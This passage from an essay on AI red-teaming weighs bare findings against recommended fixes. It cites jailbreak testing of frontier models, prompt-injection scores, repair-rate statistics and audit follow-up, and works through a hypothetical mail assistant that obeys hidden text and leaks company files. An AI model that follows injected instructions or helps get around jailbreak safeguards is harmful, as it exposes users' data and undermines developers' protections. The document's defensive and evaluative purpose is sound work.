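Government testers also report both progress and continued failure. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK team, puts the times at about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. More capable models were only slightly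 harder to break, so he attributes such gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. On one model, finding jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

Attackers improved as well. By the time of Anthropic's 2025 post, government testers had built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. OpenAI's later rounds covered hacking rather than biology, so their results aren't directly comparable. The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It says OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

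The same thing seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of which took only hours to find. OpenAI mitigated the jailbreaks it received, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Scores on known attacks are much more reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on known prompt injections delivered through connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.65 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 1. On a stronger set aimed at search and other tools, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.91. Developers can evidently make old attacks stop working, but these results don't show how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

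None of these rounds tested a limit on what a model can do after an attacker has manipulated it. Anthropic's classifiers still have to detect an attack, however well they are arranged. There is no comparable public record of how a permission rule holds up over several years of attacks and exceptions.

### The best case for point repairs

The most obvious advantage of single repairs is speed. OpenAI took one business day to fix a flaw that could let attackers take over users' sessions, and nobody should have had to wait for a new architecture to get that protection.

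Point repairs also make attackers work harder. Davies's team broke one model in ten minutes with a public attack they already knew. A repair for that one attack would have forced them to find another. By the end of the 2025 rounds, according to OpenAI, developing a universal attack against its full system set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Adding a few hours to an attack is much more useful if the defender is monitoring for attacks during that time.

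The benefit is smaller when attackers can share their work. One person may need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, but anyone who reads about it can use it within a few minutes. The mail company has the same problem if its product is popular, because an attack that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on others. A fast repair limits how long a shared attack stays useful, so the company also needs to learn about the attack quickly.

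Repairing individual vulnerabilities may eventually reveal a weakness they share. Anthropic's testers reported several ways of disguising harmful material before Cunningham and colleagues described what those attacks had in common, which was that each classifier saw only part of the exchange. A system's owner can't always see such a pattern in the first finding, and redesigning the system after every report would waste money.

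Someone has to look for the pattern, though. The mail company closed five findings with five filters, and nothing in its tracker prompted anyone to compare them. The company could require a design review at the third repair in the same class and ask one engineer to explain what the attacks have in common. The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a single finding should trigger a review if the possible harm is serious.

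### The comparison that nobody has made

The missing evidence is a comparison of similar systems that receive different remedies and then face the same adaptive testers. Even complete company records can't replace it, because owners patch the flaws that look simple and redesign around the ones that keep coming back. The redesigned systems will therefore have faced harder attacks from the start, and they could fail more often even if redesign is the better remedy.

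A direct test would start with three copies of the mail assistant, all using the same model. Engineers would repair each reported attack on the first copy, put a permission rule on the second, and leave the third alone. Twelve testers of similar skill, randomly assigned four to each copy, would attack it and learn how its defences work. After each successful attack on the first copy, the engineers would add a repair and the testers would start again. The engineers could also correct mistakes in the permission rule, as real owners would. After a few months, everyone would repeat the test with an updated model.

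The most useful measurement would be how the time needed for a successful attack changes from round to round. If it kept rising on the first copy, repairing vulnerabilities one at a time would look considerably better than its critics expect. The researchers would also have to count blocked legitimate tasks and engineers' hours, since a permission rule could resist attacks better and still be too inconvenient to keep.

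This would cost too much for a company with one mail assistant. A large developer working with a government institute could probably afford it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already given testers several configurations of the same system. Any owner can collect cheaper but weaker evidence by recording the class and remedy of each finding, then noting how much time passes and how much testing is done before another finding in that class appears.

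## Whether reports and recommendations are acted on

The mail company could receive an excellent report, agree with all of it, and still be running the same assistant a year later. People who favour recommendations expect owners to repair more weaknesses if the report explains how, while those who favour bare findings expect the extra pages to slow readers down or go unread. Records of what owners do after a test can help decide between these views, but few organisations publish such records.

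### Two in five serious AI findings

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes yearly figures on what its customers fix. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, and on a survey of 450 security professionals. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed the test data.

Customers resolved 38.4% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language model systems, the lowest rate for any kind of system, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other, was 77.3%. A year earlier, the AI rate was 21%, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*. Cobalt says that two serious findings are now left open for each one fixed, but a rate of 38.4% means about 1.6.

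A finding can be resolved without being repaired. Cobalt's *Finding States* explains that testers mark a finding "Fixed" when they can't reproduce it in a retest, but a customer can mark it "Accepted Risk" and change nothing. Cobalt's summaries don't specify whether the 38.4% includes accepted risks. A retest can miss an attack that works only intermittently or with different wording. The rate can also understate how much the risk has fallen. If the mail company cuts off the assistant's access to files, the model will still follow instructions in hidden text, and a strict tester might leave the finding open even though most of the danger is gone.

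In Cobalt's best-known figures, the fastest tenth of organisations fix half of their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. These half-lives count findings that are still open and cover every kind of system. Cobalt chose the two groups by their speed, so some gap was inevitable. But Cyentia Institute found that both groups start with about the same share of high-risk issues, which suggests that they diverge after the report arrives. The slower organisations could still have had harder problems to fix.

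For high-risk AI findings, the median time to resolve rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt takes this as a good sign, because customers who once fixed only the easy cases have moved on to harder ones. This is plausible, since the share of findings they resolved rose in the same year. The median normally leaves out findings that are still open, so a company that fixed one easy finding in two days and ignored nine others would have a median of two days.

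Cobalt attributes fast repair to continuous testing. Organisations that test this way resolve 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% for those that test mainly for compliance. In Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*, Joe Brinkley, a director at Cobalt, attributes the same 4.5-fold advantage to concentrating on verified, exploitable flaws. Both explanations could be true, but one ratio can't establish either. Cobalt also sells continuous testing, and organisations that buy it may already have had more engineers and quicker repairs.

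The survey found that 57% of leaders believe their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, compared with only 15% of the practitioners who do the work. With about 225 people in each group, the 42-point gap is too large to be due to chance. But the two groups may work at different companies, so the gap doesn't show how many leaders are wrong about their own organisation. Brinkley's explanation is that a leader's dashboard may look fine while engineers face a large backlog of alerts that lack context and may not point to exploitable flaws. Better evidence in each finding would help with that backlog, whether or not the finding came with a recommendation.

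### Which causes a report can remove

Help Net Security gives three reasons for the low repair rate for AI vulnerabilities. Few people understand both security and AI, some repairs depend on the company that supplies the model, and most AI projects are too new to have mature security processes.

A report can help most with the shortage of skills. An engineer who has never dealt with prompt injection might spend a week building a keyword filter. Two pages could save most of that week if they stated the outcome to aim for, a couple of designs that would achieve it and the attacks each would leave possible. Someone would still have to build the chosen design. Poor reports seem to be a problem. In a January survey described in Business Wire's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (2026), one in five respondents said penetration-test reports lack the depth needed to understand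 the risk or decide what to fix first. Since most respondents didn't make this complaint, better reports probably wouldn't close the whole gap.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, blames the low rate of fixes largely on flaws inside models, which customers often can't fix directly. He also advises customers to reduce the risk by blocking access to data, which they can do without the supplier. A report that separates the supplier's part of the remedy from the customer's gives the customer steps it can take immediately.

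The wording of a finding can also affect whether it is resolved. Prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of Cobalt's AI findings, and testers rate 34.4% of those as severe. If "severe" means the same as "high-risk", prompt injection makes up about two-fifths of all high-risk AI findings. A finding recorded as "the model obeys hidden text" could stay open years longer than one recorded as "a stranger can obtain a company file", so two testing firms with identical customers could publish quite different resolution rates.

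Immature processes are the hardest of the three for a tester to influence. If nobody at the mail company is responsible for the assistant, nobody will act on even a perfect design recommendation. The testers can point out that nobody is responsible, but a manager has to appoint someone. Maturing processes could explain the jump from 21% to 38% in one year, but so could better-trained engineers or more helpful suppliers, and Cobalt's figures don't separate these explanations.

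### Machine-found bugs and the people who fix them

Vulnerability findings alone are harder to act on in open-source software, where many maintainers are unpaid. AI developers and security companies now use language models to search this public code for flaws and send the maintainers what they find. Critics say that the senders have automated finding flaws, which is the easier part of the job, and left volunteers the harder work of dealing with them.

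*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research that is not yet peer reviewed, shows that the dispute has changed a good deal in the past year. In 2025, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained that most reports written by language models were invalid. Only about 5% of the reports curl received that year described real vulnerabilities, and curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026. By October the same maintainer described a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly about problems of low or medium severity. At another project, wolfSSL, the share of reports confirmed reached 97%. Anthropic, one of the companies sending such reports, expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. Others reply that vulnerabilities are already being found faster than they can be fixed.

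How much a proposed fix would help depends on which of these situations a maintainer is in. Suppose that checking a report takes half an hour, writing a fix takes four hours, and reviewing someone else's fix takes one hour. If 5 of 100 reports are real, the maintainer spends 50 hours checking and 20 fixing. Good fixes supplied with the reports would cut the total from 70 hours to 55, a saving of about a fifth, so this maintainer mainly needs fewer false reports. If 97 are real, good fixes would cut the total from 438 hours to 147, a saving of two-thirds. But if half of those 97 fixes were wrong and the maintainer had to write replacements, the saving would fall to about a fifth.

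Lbath and colleagues collected the share of reported bugs that got fixed under several programmes:

| Programme | How the findings arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
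| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Owners fixed 58% to 94% of the selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the method of delivery can't explain the whole difference, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of the bugs. Most of the newer programmes count fixes up to a certain date, so a recent unfixed report lowers the fix rate as much as one that a maintainer has ignored for months. This may account for part of the gap between Anthropic's two rows, if the reviewed reports tended to go out earlier.

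Comparing OSS-Fuzz with syzbot is fairer because both figures cover the first 90 days after a report. Both systems find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs, and both did so before language models were used for this, so the low repair rate for bulk reports predates those models. OSS-Fuzz normally supplies the input that triggers the bug, without a patch. Project teams still fixed 71% of the bugs within 90 days, evidently without needing outside advice on how to fix them. It probably helped that the reports arrived through a system the teams had already built into their work.

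Repair times suggest that bare findings are not overwhelming everyone. The number of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Yet at the Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerability reports to software vendors, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Chrome's developers fixed reports that credit an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than outside reports in general.

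The Zero Day Initiative's median is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only fixed cases. It wouldn't change if an overloaded maintainer fixed a few bugs at the usual speed and never reached the rest. The initiative's 120-day deadline also gives vendors a strong reason to take about the same time to fix bugs every year. None of the reports in the sample credits an AI system. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, although it rests on only 28 cases.

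Much of the growth in catalogued vulnerabilities comes from vendors' records about their own software, which rose 2.8 times, while third parties' records rose 1.6 times. Three vendors also report shipping many times more fixes after searching their own code. Overload seems worst where one organisation finds the bugs and another has to fix them without pay. A red team the mail company hired to deliver five findings is in a much better position, because the company asked for them and has presumably set aside money to deal with them.

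### Sending a fix with the report

Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use language models to find bugs send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. They label this as their own deduction, which hasn't been tested against the records.

Some figures in their review also support this. In one programme, apparently Patch the Planet, maintainers merged 69% of the patches, while only 24% of all reported bugs had been fixed. Automated security updates to the outside components a software project uses both report a problem and fix it. In earlier research, projects accepted 65% of these updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build.

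Both figures probably overstate how well the remedy works, because people who write patches can choose the bugs that are easiest to patch and the maintainers who are most likely to welcome them. Updating a component often requires little more than changing a version number, whereas separating the mail assistant into two models could take three months. A patch can also be wrong, like the automated repairs that left variants of an attack working, and the maintainer then has to find the mistake as well as the bug.

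Neither Cobalt nor Lbath and colleagues compare similar reports with and without recommendations, so their data can't confirm that advice leads to more repairs or that it gets in the way. It is still sensible to believe that advice leads to more repairs.

A testing company could run a trial with its own customers to learn whether specific remedies lead to more findings being resolved. It would pick half of its high-risk findings at random and give each a specific remedy. The other half would get the same evidence and a one-line reference to general guidance. Customers could ask the tester questions about any finding. A year later, someone who didn't know which findings had come with a specific remedy would retest them all, using variants of each attack. If 38% of findings normally get resolved, the company would need about 385 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 48%.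 It would need more in practice, because a customer tends to fix or ignore its findings together. The testers would still give full advice immediately on anything urgent.

### Publicity

An owner may know what to do but have no particular reason to do it. Publishing test results that name the owner can provide a reason. The usual example involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. An earlier audit had named several companies and published their products' error rates, which were highest for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products and found that the named companies had reduced their errors, especially for that group.

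This supports the findings-only view more than the case for recommendations. The audit mainly produced error rates, and the companies worked out their own fixes. The companies could expect customers, journalists and competitors to understand the error rates, and anyone with a suitable set of photographs could check whether the rates had improved.

The companies weren't a random sample, though. Auditors tend to pick prominent companies, which have engineers to spare and reputations to protect. A small firm whose customers never read about audits might have done nothing. Face-analysis software was also improving quickly in those years, so some of the errors would probably have disappeared without the audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested companies that the first audit hadn't covered, and those did worse on darker-skinned women. But without earlier results for those companies, they couldn't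 compare how much each group had improved. The well-known audits aren't a random sample either, because an audit that a company ignores without consequence is seldom cited as an example.

Publicity also poses a risk for the mail company that it didn't pose for face analysis, because a published injection helps people steal files. After giving the supplier time to respond, a tester could publish the product's name, the success rate and the kind of file that leaked, but withhold the working message. This would put the most pressure on suppliers with many customers. The mail company is one of those customers, and a red team working for it under a confidential contract can't threaten it with publicity.

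### Follow-up

Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), relies more on repeated follow-up. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations that year. It generally checks on open recommendations at least once a year and posts their status in a public database. It writes to agency heads about the recommendations it considers most important, and sent 31 such letters in 2025. It also began writing to finance and information chiefs at selected agencies.

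Agencies had implemented 77% of GAO's past recommendations, against a target of 80%. The figure for 2024 was 70%, but the apparent improvement may come from a change in the measure. GAO used to check implementation after four years and now checks after five, because it found that increasingly complex problems take longer to fix. Under the old measure, the rate was between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023. Almost a quarter of recommendations remain undone after five years, even with regular reminders and Congress watching.

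The auditors' position helps a great deal. Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets, requested or mandated the work that takes up 96% of the resources GAO spends on audits and other engagements, so GAO mostly examines subjects that Congress already cares about. GAO also decides what to recommend, judges whether the agency has done it, and has a published target to meet, which gives its staff some reason to prefer advice that agencies can follow. Some agencies would have made the change anyway. Before GAO claims a benefit from its work, its staff must document a cause-and-effect link, which is a stricter test than whether the agency implemented the recommendation.

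State auditors can report even higher rates. Colorado's state auditor made 1,200 recommendations in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and by June 2025 the audited bodies had implemented 94% of those they had agreed to. They had agreed to 98%, so they had implemented about 92% of the total. The gap between the two rates is small in Colorado, but it could be large for a red team. If the mail company accepted two cheap recommendations out of ten and carried out both, it could report a rate of 100%. Colorado's higher rate also doesn't show that its follow-up works better than GAO's, because its recommendations may have been easier to carry out.

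Testers can follow up without recommendations by asking every six months whether a finding is still open. But when a finding will never close, a recommendation gives both sides something definite to discuss. With prompt injection, for example, the answer to "Have you fixed it?" will always be no, but the tester can still ask whether the assistant's access to files has been removed.

The mail company could get a modest version of this by paying for about two days of a tester's time. The tester would return after six months and again after a year, ask for evidence on each recommendation the company accepted, and rerun a few attacks. Testers don't have the backing of Congress, so they need another way to reach someone with authority. The contract could let them send a list of overdue recommendations directly to the chief executive or the board, including any that a manager rejected without giving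 a reason.
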